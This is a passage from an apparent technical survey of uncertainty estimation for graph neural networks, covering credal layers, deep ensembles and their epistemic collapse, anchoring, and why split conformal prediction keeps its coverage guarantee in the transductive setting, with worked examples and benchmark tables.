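The main version, CredalLJ, feeds the vectors from all layers and the original features into this last layer. A simpler version, Credal Final, uses only the last vector. Tolloso and Bacciu removed classes from training on six graphs, four of them heterophilous and two, Coauthor and Reddit2, homophilous. Each cell gives the AUC-ROC for aleatoric and then epistemic uncertainty:

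| Graph | Ordinary ensemble | Credal Final | CredalLJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 74.0 / 30.2 | 76.3 / 67.3 | 72.4 / 77.7 |
| Squirrel | 58.3 / 59.1 | 75.0 / 65.9 | 73.9 / 77.0 |
| ArXiv | 58.2 / 65.5 | 64.7 / 65.7 | 65.8 / 63.8 |
| Patents | 48.2 / 60.4 | 68.9 / 69.7 | 70.8 / 60.1 |
| Coauthor | 95.3 / 94.8 | 74.8 / 50.7 | 86.6 / 70.9 |
| Reddit2 | 58.8 / 72.1 | 70.6 / 69.4 | 66.4 / 67.3 |

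CredalLJ ranks first on all four heterophilous graphs if we take the better number in each cell. It leads Credal Final by at most about two points, so most of the gain on these graphs comes from the credal layer and its training, and little from using all the layers.

The experiment also included a nearest-neighbour score on the joined vectors, much like JLDE. It reached about 70 on Chameleon and Squirrel but fell below 50 on the other four graphs. It was 32 on Coauthor, where nodes from missing classes lay closer to familiar data than nodes from known classes did. Fuchsgruber and colleagues had not found this on CoraML, which is also homophilous, so the success of a joint density estimate may depend heavily on details such as how the vectors are scaled and whether they include the raw features.

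Taking the better of the epistemic and aleatoric scores in each cell also gives CredalLJ an advantage that a user would not have. Its epistemic score is better on Chameleon and Squirrel and its aleatoric score is better on ArXiv and Patents, but a user without examples from the missing classes cannot tell which to trust. On the epistemic score alone, which is the one meant to reveal unfamiliar nodes, the ordinary ensemble beats CredalLJ on four of the six graphs.

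## Ensembles of graph neural networks

The ordinary ensemble, a baseline in most of the comparisons above, needs neither a new architecture nor a new loss. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed it in 2017, and it is now usually called a deep ensemble. It consists of several copies of the same network, typically five or ten, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty. The copies should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where it depends partly on the random start. Unlike a deep ensemble, GETS combines several calibrators for one trained network.

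Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues (2026), in *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, describe the deep ensemble as the model that every new method has to beat. Much of its reputation comes from computer vision, and their results on graphs are uneven. In the tests of credal networks, the ensemble's epistemic score did well on Coauthor but worse than guessing on Chameleon. It also did worse than guessing on Cora, with an AUC-ROC of 44 for missing classes.

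### From disagreement to uncertainty

For a numerical target, each of the $M$ members predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's forecast is an equal mixture of these distributions, with mean $\mu=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m$ and variance

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(\mu_m-\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

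Suppose five networks predict a molecule's energy gap as 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 electronvolts, each with a variance of 0.25. The mean is 2.0, and the epistemic variance is (0.01 + 0.01)/5 = 0.004. The total variance is 0.254, which gives a standard deviation of 0.504, compared with 0.500 for a single member. A true value of 3.5 would lie about three standard deviations from the prediction. The ensemble and each of its members assign a very low probability to such an error, so training four more networks does not help the user anticipate it.

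The NLL of a normal forecast shows the price of such an error:

$$-\log p(y)=\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If we treat the combined forecast as normal, the ensemble has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 4.66, compared with 4.73 for a single network with a mean of 2.0. If the five means had been 0.8, 1.4, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2, the epistemic variance would have been 0.72. The true value would then have been 1.5 standard deviations from the ensemble mean, and the NLL would have been 2.06.

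For classification, the entropy split from the introduction applies to the members' class probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the epistemic part is the entropy of their average prediction minus the aleatoric part.

If five networks give a paper a 70%, 72%, 68%, 70% and 70% chance of being about theory, the total uncertainty is 0.611, of which only 0.0004 is epistemic. In both regression and classification, the epistemic part measures how much the members' predictions differ. If different random initializations lead to similar predictions, the epistemic part is small, however little the networks have learned about the input.

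### A constant guess beats the ensemble on road speeds

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tests whether random starts make ensemble members disagree enough on graphs. The first test uses PEMS, a road network on which a model must fill in missing traffic speeds. The nodes have no informative features, so the graph networks receive the known speeds as inputs. The test compares a graph convolutional network (GCN), an ensemble of five GCNs, and two models that represent uncertainty in other ways.

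A Bayesian graph network learns a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Its designers start from a prior distribution $p(w)$ and fit an approximate posterior $q(w)$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[\log p(\text{labels}\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr),$$

where the last term measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. To predict, one draws several sets of weights from $q$ and combines the outputs as in an ensemble. Some versions also treat the edges as random. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper approximation. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time. Repeated passes through one trained network then give different answers, and their spread serves as the epistemic uncertainty.

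A graph Gaussian process has no network at all. It treats the values at all nodes as jointly normal, with a covariance matrix $K$ that makes well-connected nodes similar. The Matérn version used on PEMS derives $K$ from the graph Laplacian $L$, the matrix with each node's degree on the diagonal and −1 for each edge:

$$K\propto\Bigl(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2}I+L\Bigr)^{-\nu}$$

The parameters $\nu$ and $\kappa$ control how smooth the values are and how far the similarity extends. Conditioning the normal distribution on the measured values then gives a mean and a variance for each unlabelled node. By construction, uncertainty grows with distance from the data. For example, if every node has a prior variance of 1 and one node is measured exactly, a node whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one keeps a variance of $1-0.9^2=0.19$, and one with a correlation of 0.1 keeps 0.99.

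The last competitor was a constant: the mean and variance of the training speeds, whatever the road.

| Method | NLL | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One GCN | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian GCN | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Graph Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble's errors are smaller than those of the constant guess, but its negative log-likelihood is far worse because its variances are much too small. The probability density at the true speed is about 2.8 times as high under the constant guess as under the ensemble (geometric mean). The ensemble's uncertainty is low at almost every node and sometimes peaks at nodes whose speeds the model was given.

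Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that PEMS favours the Gaussian process, because speeds vary smoothly along roads and there are no features for a network to use. Borovitskiy also created the benchmark and helped to develop the Matérn process. Neither point affects the comparison with the constant guess, which is stronger evidence against the ensemble.

### Small gains on eight datasets

PEMS could be an exception, so Vieira and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles of five on seven more datasets, averaging ten runs. Four of the datasets are for classification. The other three are for regression, on the nodes of Artnetviews and Chameleon and on the energy gap of molecules in QM9. The team cut QM9 to 5% of its size to test the effect of scarce data.

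| Dataset | NLL, one network | NLL, ensemble | Calibration error, one network | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.612 | 0.600 | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| CiteSeer | 0.929 | 0.929 | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Tolokers2 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| MolHIV | 0.115 | 0.112 | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Chameleon | 0.868 | 0.749 | 13.7% | 26.6% |
| QM9 (5%) | 0.833 | 0.803 | 56.8% | 59.5% |

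For the last three rows, calibration error is twice the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals.

Vieira and colleagues put the NLL differences on a common scale by calculating the likelihood ratio $\exp(\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{one}}-\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}})$, the factor by which the ensemble raises the probability of a typical true answer. The gain in classification was below 1%, except on Cora, where it was about 1%. The gain in regression was typically about 5%, and the largest was about 14% on Chameleon, where the gain varied widely between runs. Published results from computer vision show gains of about 20% for both kinds of task. The difference is large, especially in classification, but the graphs may not account for all of it because the vision results come from different data and networks.

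Ten members gave almost the same results as five, and the gains did not grow under distribution shift. Vieira and colleagues tested this by training on nodes whose neighbours have few links to one another and testing on nodes whose neighbours are densely linked. On Artnetviews, the share of variance that the ensemble explained ($R^2$) fell from 0.60 to 0.36, and on Tolokers2 average precision fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Despite these drops, the ensemble's likelihood gain stayed below 3% on Artnetviews and below 1% on Tolokers2.

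### Better means, not better variances

An ensemble can lower NLL by making smaller errors or by estimating the size of its errors more accurately. In regression, keeping the ensemble's mean and changing its variance separates the two effects. One variant used the variance of a randomly chosen member, and another used the average of the members' variances, which leaves out the disagreement between members. On Artnetviews and QM9, both variants had nearly the same NLL as the full ensemble, so almost all of the gain came from the averaged mean. On Chameleon, the disagreement contributed somewhat more.

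Classification does not allow this separation, because one set of probabilities expresses both the answer and the confidence. Vieira and colleagues instead compared the ensemble's NLL with the average NLL of its members. Because $-\log$ is convex, the ensemble's NLL can't exceed that average, and the two are equal when all members give the true label the same probability. If two members give the true label 50% and 90%, the gap is 0.043, compared with 0.0004 if they give it 68% and 72%. The measured gaps were close to zero and smaller than the differences between runs of a single network. The best single runs sometimes matched the ensemble.

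Vieira and colleagues found that epistemic variance was well below aleatoric variance in every regression, whereas Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal had found about five times as much epistemic as aleatoric variance in a computer vision task. In classification, epistemic uncertainty rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum possible entropy. Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse. The ensemble members compute nearly the same function, but with different weights. If their weights were the same, a network with the average of those weights would do as well as a single member, and it generally did worse.

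An ensemble's variance is at least as large as the average variance of its members, and its errors are usually smaller, so its intervals should contain the truth more often. This can worsen calibration only if the members' intervals were already too wide. Since calibration did worsen on Chameleon and QM9, the single networks there were probably under-confident, and more disagreement among them would have made the ensemble's intervals even wider. On PEMS, the lack of disagreement did harm calibration, because the variances were too small.

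### Why smooth predictions limit disagreement

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why ensemble members' predictions differ little on node-level tasks. All members are trained to fit the same labelled nodes, and message passing tends to make neighbouring nodes' predictions similar. The members' predictions therefore cannot differ much at the nodes in between unless the labelled nodes are far apart. In a demonstration on a path of 100 nodes, networks that ignored the edges gave widely different predictions at the nodes between the labelled ones. The predictions of graph convolutional networks differed less, and those of deeper ones barely differed.

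To measure smoothness, they use the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences across edges:

$$\mathcal{E}(z)=\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}(z_i-z_j)^2$$

Let $f$ be the predictions of a network trained from a random start. Assume that its average energy is at most $\rho$, and that its average squared error at each labelled node is at most $\varepsilon^2$. If $S$ is the set of labelled nodes and every connected part of the graph contains one, the epistemic variance summed over all nodes satisfies

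$$V_{\text{epi}}\le\inf_{a>0}\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}+a|S|\varepsilon^2}{\lambda_a}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels to within $\varepsilon$, so $\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the energy left over for disagreement. The denominator, $\lambda_a$, is the minimum of $\mathcal{E}(x)+a\sum_{s\in S}x_s^2$ over all vectors $x$ of length 1. It is small when some nodes are only weakly connected to the labelled ones.

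The proof splits a member's predictions into the mean $\bar f$ and a deviation $e$. The deviation averages to zero, so the cross term disappears:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(e)]=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(f)]-\mathcal{E}(\bar f)\le\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}$$

The inequality holds because the mean also fits the labels to within $\varepsilon$, so its energy is at least $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$. The definition of $\lambda_a$ bounds the squared length of $e$ by $(\mathcal{E}(e)+a\sum_{s\in S}e_s^2)/\lambda_a$. Averaging over random starts gives the bound.

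When the networks fit the labels exactly, the bound simplifies to $(\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min})/\lambda_U$, where $\lambda_U$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian block for the unlabelled nodes. For three nodes in a row with labels of 0 and 1 at the ends, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 0.5, which gives $\mathcal{E}_{\min}=0.25+0.25=0.5$. The middle node has two neighbours, so $\lambda_U=2$. If the average energy is at most 0.6, the variance at the middle node is at most 0.1/2 = 0.05. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends, $\lambda_U$ falls to about 0.098. The same excess energy of 0.1 then allows a total variance of up to 1.02, or 0.11 per node, so the bound allows the networks to disagree more far from the labels.

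The explanation depends on the theorem's assumption that $\rho$ is small. An earlier result shows that the energy of a graph convolutional network's node vectors shrinks with every layer, but only for a simple version of the network with small enough trained weights. Several networks in the experiments had attention or extra layers between rounds of message passing. The bound also doesn't cover tasks with one answer per graph, such as those on molecules, where the gains were just as small.

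The bound also does not explain why the Bayesian GCN did so much better than the ensemble on PEMS, since both pass messages over the same roads. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members converge to different optima that give nearly the same predictions, while the Bayesian network samples weights around one optimum, which spreads its predictions further. The theorem cannot test this idea because it does not account for how training proceeds.

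Heterophily might let ensemble members disagree more, because predictions then have to change from neighbour to neighbour. This would fit the larger gain on Chameleon, a heterophilous graph. But heterophily can raise both $\rho$ and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, and the members will disagree only if they capture the changes differently.

### Where ensembles do well

Ensembles did better in some other experiments. Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, trained models on one part of a graph and tested them on a structurally different part. In the hardest version, the training nodes lay close to one well-connected node, and a single network was 14 points less accurate on distant nodes. Deep ensembles were the best of six methods at recognising the distant nodes, with an average rank of 1.1 over seven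 graphs. When the training nodes were the most popular ones, the ensemble ranked 2.1 on average, behind the softmax entropy of a single network at 1.4.

Such a result is compatible with epistemic collapse because a ranking does not depend on scale. Suppose the epistemic variance is 0.0004 at familiar nodes and 0.004 at distant ones. Ranking nodes by this variance separates the two groups perfectly. But if the aleatoric variance is 0.25, the prediction intervals have almost the same width everywhere, so the NLL and the coverage hardly change. An ensemble may therefore help flag unfamiliar nodes even when its intervals are no better than a single network's.

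Results on calibration under shift challenge the negative findings more directly. Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, turned images of handwritten digits into graphs of small image regions, trained networks on upright digits and tested them on rotated ones. They also tested their own method, anchoring, which imitates an ensemble with a single network. Anchoring subtracts a randomly chosen reference vector, the anchor, from an internal vector and gives the network both the difference and the anchor. At prediction time, the method averages the network's answers for ten different anchors. The table gives the ECE for GatedGCN, a message-passing network, and GPS, a graph transformer that also lets distant nodes exchange information.

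| Method | GatedGCN, 10° | GatedGCN, 40° | GPS, 10° | GPS, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 5.9% | 24.5% | 4.4% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble | 3.8% | 18.5% | 2.6% | 19.5% |
| One anchored network | 2.9% | 16.2% | 3.7% | 23.9% |
| Ensemble of anchored networks | 1.8% | 11.4% | 2.3% | 16.4% |

The ensemble reduced ECE in every column, by about a quarter to two fifths. It also reduced ECE in all six other graph-level tests under shift, but only one reduction was large, from 55.1% to 42.3% on coloured digits. An ECE of 42.3% is still far too high to rely on the ensemble's confidence estimates.

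One reason for the mixed record is that averaging cannot raise confidence, since the highest probability in an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their highest probabilities. An ensemble therefore helps when its members are over-confident, as networks often are on shifted data. It cannot correct under-confidence, which Hsu and colleagues found on six of seven graphs without a shift, and any gain in accuracy widens the gap between accuracy and confidence. Temperature scaling can correct both over-confidence and under-confidence.

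### Making the members differ on purpose

If random starts produce too little diversity, an ensemble's members can differ in other ways. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 ways of producing diversity on 14 node-classification datasets. It measured the diversity of two networks as the share of nodes that exactly one of them classifies correctly. New random starts produced the least diversity. Combining networks that use the direction of edges with networks that ignore it produced slightly more. Varying the training settings came next, then varying the architecture, and varying the training data produced the most.

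On a graph of Amazon products, changing the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 was enough to nearly double the diversity. Among networks of different depths, the one with no message passing differed most from the rest. This would be expected from the smoothness argument, since such a network can give neighbours unrelated predictions.

Networks trained from different random starts still varied somewhat in their predictions. On a citation graph where the label is a paper's year of publication, exactly one of two such networks was right on 13% of the nodes. This need not contradict epistemic collapse, because two networks can choose different labels when their probabilities are almost the same, as when one gives a class 51% and the other gives it 49%.

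Dividing the training data by node homophily worked best, with one network trained on nodes that mostly resemble their neighbours and another on nodes that mostly do not. On the Amazon graph, sending each test node to the matching network raised accuracy by 18 points over a network trained on all the data. A user can't route nodes this way, because a node's homophily depends on its label, which is unknown. Deng and colleagues instead used validation nodes to learn how to weight the networks. With at most three networks, accuracy was 0.7% to 3.9% higher than that of the best single network, and a fourth added little.

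These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration or NLL. They show that diverse members make different mistakes, but not that their disagreement is the right size to use as a variance, so chemists who use ensembles for molecules often recalibrate the spread afterwards. Anchoring is the better-tested source of diversity for calibration, since it lowered ECE both alone and with an ensemble.

### The cost of several networks

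An ensemble's training time grows in proportion to its number of members. Trivedi and colleagues compared the speed of a three-member ensemble with that of anchoring on graphs made from coloured digits and from sentences, measuring training time in seconds per pass through the data and prediction time in seconds.

| Method | Digits, training | Digits, prediction | Sentences, training | Sentences, prediction |
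|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 18.5 | 25.8 | 10.8 | 18.5 |
| Ensemble of three | 55.4 | 59.4 | 32.4 | 29.0 |
| Anchoring at the first layer | 22.1 | 181.5 | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| Anchoring late in the network | 18.5 | 28.0 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| Late anchoring, pretrained network | 8.6 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |

Late anchoring takes little more time than one network because the ten anchors affect only the last layers. Anchoring at the first layer means repeating nearly the whole calculation for each anchor, and on the digits this took three times as long as the ensemble. The last row leaves out the time to train the original network. An earlier version of the study, *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), found that ensembles were the most accurate on most datasets, but anchoring had the lowest calibration error in seven of eight tests under shift.

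Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, but it still needs repeated predictions. A Bayesian network stores a distribution for each weight, which usually doubles the number of parameters, and can be difficult to train. For PEMS, Vieira and colleagues had to halve the width of their Bayesian network. An exact Gaussian process has no network to train, but its computation time grows with the cube of the number of labelled nodes.

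Some methods need only one pass. The Graph Posterior Network took about half as long as an ensemble of ten to predict on ogbn-arxiv. The random-set network of Woodley and colleagues changes only the last layer, so that it assigns belief to sets of classes as well as single classes. Epistemic uncertainty is high if much of the belief goes to sets with several classes. The random-set network's epistemic score detected missing classes better than the ensemble's on five of nine graphs and worse on four. On one of those four, a patent graph, it scored 42, which is below random guessing.

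Vieira and colleagues suggest that users who have already trained several networks keep only the one that does best on validation data. Its predictions may be nearly as good as the ensemble's, and making them requires running only one network.

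## Why conformal prediction keeps its coverage on a fixed graph

Conformal prediction comes with a coverage guarantee, which rescaling, posterior networks and ensembles lack. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method in a 2005 book. The usual version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained network unchanged and sets the threshold using a separate group of labelled nodes, called the calibration nodes.

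### Choosing the threshold

For $n$ calibration nodes and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the method has three steps:

1. Compute the non-conformity score of each calibration node's true label. A simple score is one minus the probability that the network gives to that label.
2. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
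3. For each new node, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 19 calibration nodes and a 90% target, $k=20\times 0.9=18$. Suppose the three largest scores are 0.66, 0.74 and 0.91. The 18th smallest is 0.74, so each set contains the labels with probability at least $1-0.74=0.26$. A paper with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets one label, and a paper with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gets two. If four topics have a probability of 0.25 each, the set is empty. Other scores give sets of different sizes, but the same coverage argument applies.

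The 90% comes from ranking the score of a new node's true label together with the 19 calibration scores. If every ordering of the 20 scores is equally likely and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the true label exactly when the rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20.

The $n+1$ in the formula matters most for small samples. With ten calibration nodes, the ninth smallest score looks like the natural choice for 90%, but a new score falls at or below it only 9/11 of the time, or 82%. The formula picks the tenth instead, which gives 91%. With fewer than nine calibration nodes, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only way to guarantee 90% is to include every label. A 99% target needs at least 99 nodes. In general, as Maneriker, Vadlamani and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction*, state the result,

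$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. Ties can push coverage above it, but they cannot push coverage below the target.

### Why message passing seems to break the guarantee

The rank argument relies on exchangeability, which is easy to justify when the cases are separate images. The network was trained without the calibration or test images, so each score depends only on its own image, and if the images are drawn at random, the scores are exchangeable. Training images cannot be used for calibration because the network has already been fitted to their labels, so their scores would be too low.

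In the transductive setting, the features of calibration and test nodes reach the training nodes through message passing and so affect the learned weights. Linked nodes also exchange messages during prediction. In the five-paper graph, if C is a calibration node and D is a test node, C's score depends on D's features.

Clarkson, in *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022), concluded that scores are not exchangeable in the transductive setting and excluded it. His method for the inductive setting, NAPS, sets a separate threshold for each test node from the calibration nodes in its neighbourhood, which works poorly when labels are scarce. Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski, in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), tested NAPS on CoraML with 5.2% of the nodes used for calibration. NAPS could not produce a set for 79% of the test nodes because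 they had no calibration nodes among their direct neighbours.

### A random sample from a fixed list

Zargarbashi and colleagues showed that the transductive setting does not need such a method. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023) independently reached the same conclusion by a very similar argument in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*. Its first author, Kexin Huang, is not the Huang who compared the temperature-scaling methods.

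Call the calibration and test nodes together the pool. During training, the network uses the features and edges of the pool but none of its labels. After training, every node in the pool has a score for its true label. This score is a fixed number, even where nobody knows the label yet. Message passing may have made the numbers depend on one another in complicated ways, but they are the same whichever nodes we pick for calibration. If we pick $n$ nodes at random and leave $m$ for testing, the calibration scores are a simple random sample from a fixed list of $n+m$ numbers. Each possible sample has the same probability:

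$$\frac{1}{\binom{n+m}{n}}$$

Given the $n$ calibration nodes and any one test node, each of these $n+1$ nodes was equally likely to be the test node, so the rank argument applies as before.

Suppose a pool has four papers with scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, three of them are used for calibration, and the target coverage is 75%. Then $k=3$, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. If the paper with score 0.8 is used for calibration, the threshold is 0.8 and the test paper's prediction set contains its true label. If that paper is the test paper, the threshold is 0.5 and the set excludes its true label. Each paper is equally likely to be the test paper, so coverage is exactly 75%. The paper with score 0.8 might have garbled features that also raised its neighbours' scores. Without the garbling, the four scores would be different, but coverage would still be 75%.

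In this example, the prediction set for one paper always leaves out its true label, and the sets for the other three always include theirs. The 75% coverage therefore applies to a paper drawn at random from the pool, not to any particular paper, such as one that the network has confidently misclassified.

### The theorem and its conditions

The result of Huang and colleagues is as follows. Take a fixed graph and a score that does not change when we renumber the nodes in the pool, along with their features and edges. Hide the pool's labels during training, draw the $n$ calibration nodes from the pool at random, and set the threshold as above. Then for each of the $m$ test nodes,

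$$P\bigl(Y_{n+j}\in C(X_{n+j})\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad j=1,\dots,m.$$

The condition on numbering is easy to meet. Zargarbashi and colleagues express it as permutation equivariance. If $g(X,A)$ is the table of predictions for features $X$ and edges $A$, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders the nodes, then

$$g(PX,\,PAP^{\top})=P\,g(X,A).$$

Reordering the nodes of a graph does not change a message-passing network's prediction for any node, because each node sums the messages from its neighbours and a sum does not depend on order.

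Without this condition, the numbering might reveal which nodes are for calibration. *HeAD-CP* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) proves a version that does not need the condition. The proof takes the trained network as given and requires only that the scores use no labels from the pool and that the split is uniformly random. The network could even use node numbers as a feature, provided the numbers were unrelated to the split.

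The labels in the pool must stay hidden during tuning as well as training. If a user fits a temperature on the calibration nodes and then uses the same nodes to set the threshold, the scores depend on which nodes the user picked, and the proof no longer applies. Fitting one temperature on a thousand nodes would probably do little harm, but a calibrator with many parameters could make the calibration scores misleadingly low. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid the problem by tuning their method on a separate set of labelled nodes.

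Random selection is the hardest condition to meet in practice, because people rarely label nodes at random. But it applies only to the pool from which the calibration nodes are drawn. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow the training and validation nodes to depend on one another in any way. A team that has labeled a biased set of papers, such as the most cited ones, can therefore train on that set and label a random sample of the remaining papers for calibration. If the team calibrated on the most cited papers instead, it would lose the coverage guarantee.

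Finally, the graph must not change after calibration. *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2024) points out that new nodes send messages to the calibration nodes and shift their scores. The guarantee also holds if the network trains on only part of the graph and all the remaining nodes appear together before calibration.

The theorem does not require independent nodes or homophily. Phan and Nguyen checked this on ten graphs with edge homophily from 0.05 to 0.81, using three types of network and six scores. With a 90% target, average coverage was at least 90.0% in all 180 combinations.

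In the literature on conformal prediction, "inductive" often means the split method and "transductive" the full method, rather than how much of the graph the network sees. The full method is much slower and does not set labelled data aside.

### How much coverage varies between deployments

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples a user might have drawn, but in practice the user draws one sample and keeps the resulting threshold. If that sample happens to contain too few difficult nodes, the threshold is too low and the prediction sets are too small. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, describe the coverage a user gets as a draw from a distribution whose mean is the guaranteed value.

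If there are many test nodes and no ties, this is the beta distribution, the two-class case of the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\text{coverage}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k)$$

Only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the scores as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is then the threshold itself, which is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers. With $p=k/(n+1)$, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is

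$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n+2}}.$$

For a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration nodes, 3.0 with 99 and just under 1 with 999. With 19 nodes, coverage has a 20% chance of being below 85% and an 8% chance of being below 80%. Ramos and colleagues put these probabilities at about 15% and 4% for 30 nodes. With 999 nodes, coverage has only about a 2% chance of being below 88%.

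Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated how many calibration cases a user needs. Getting coverage within five percentage points of a 90% target with 95% probability takes 128 cases. Getting within one point takes 3,448, which is more than all the nodes in Cora. Hsu and colleagues set aside 5% of Cora's nodes, about 134, which would be enough only for the five-point margin.

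Calibration also uses labels that could otherwise go to training. Where labels are scarce, Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest dividing them equally among training, validation and calibration. A larger training set would make the network more accurate and so tend to shrink the prediction sets, while a larger calibration set makes their coverage more predictable.

A guarantee about average coverage may be of little use when the calibration set is small. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a guarantee for the coverage of the single predictor in use. According to the beta distribution, with 19 calibration nodes and the 18th smallest score as the threshold, coverage falls below 90% in 42% of deployments. Using the largest score instead reduces this to $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%, but makes the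 prediction sets larger. With 29 nodes, using the largest score reduces it to just under 5%.

### The exact result for a finite test set

A graph has a limited number of test nodes, so chance also affects which scores end up among them. Huang and colleagues derived the exact distribution of the coverage for $m$ test nodes without ties. Suppose that the sets contain the true label for at most $j$ of them. The threshold is then among the $k+j$ lowest scores in the pool, so at least $k$ of those scores belong to calibration nodes. The reverse is also true, which turns the question into one about drawing balls from an urn. If $H$ is the number of calibration nodes among the $k+j$ lowest scores, it has a hypergeometric distribution, and

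$$P(\text{at most } j \text{ covered})=P(H\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{n}{i}\binom{m}{k+j-i}}{\binom{n+m}{k+j}}.$$

With 19 calibration nodes and 100 test nodes, the chance that the sets cover 80 or fewer is 10.6%, compared with 8.3% for an unlimited number of test nodes. Marques reached the same distribution in a different form, the beta-binomial, without considering graphs. Its standard deviation is the earlier one multiplied by $\sqrt{(n+m+1)/m}$. For a 90% target this gives, in percentage points:

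| Calibration nodes | 100 test nodes | 1,000 test nodes | Unlimited test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 999 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

A small test set therefore makes measured coverage noisy even if the threshold is good. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) makes the same point. If someone calibrates on 99 nodes, tests on 100 and finds 86% coverage, the result is within one standard deviation of the target and gives no reason to suspect a fault. For a pool of fixed size, measured coverage varies least when the calibration and test sets are about equally large.

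### Rescaled probabilities against conformal sets

Huang and colleagues tested how often prediction sets built from rescaled probabilities contain the true label. They trained a graph convolutional network on 20% of the nodes of each of eight graphs and used another 10% for validation. They drew calibration nodes from the remaining 70%, taking up to 1,000 but never more than half of that pool. They averaged the results over ten trained networks, with 100 random splits for each.

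For the rescaling methods, they added labels in order of probability until the total exceeded the 95% target. A paper with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 would get two labels, with a total of 97%. The conformal method was CF-GNN, their own, which uses a second network to make the sets smaller before an ordinary conformal step sets the threshold. The second network trains on held-out nodes that play no part in the final calibration, so the theorem still applies. Coverage was as follows, in per cent:

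| Graph | One temperature | CaGCN | GATS | Conformal (CF-GNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 94.6 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 95.2 |
| DBLP | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 95.2 |
| CiteSeer | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| PubMed | 89.9 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 95.3 |
| Amazon Computers | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 95.2 |
| Amazon Photos | 96.2 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| Coauthor CS | 95.7 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 95.2 |
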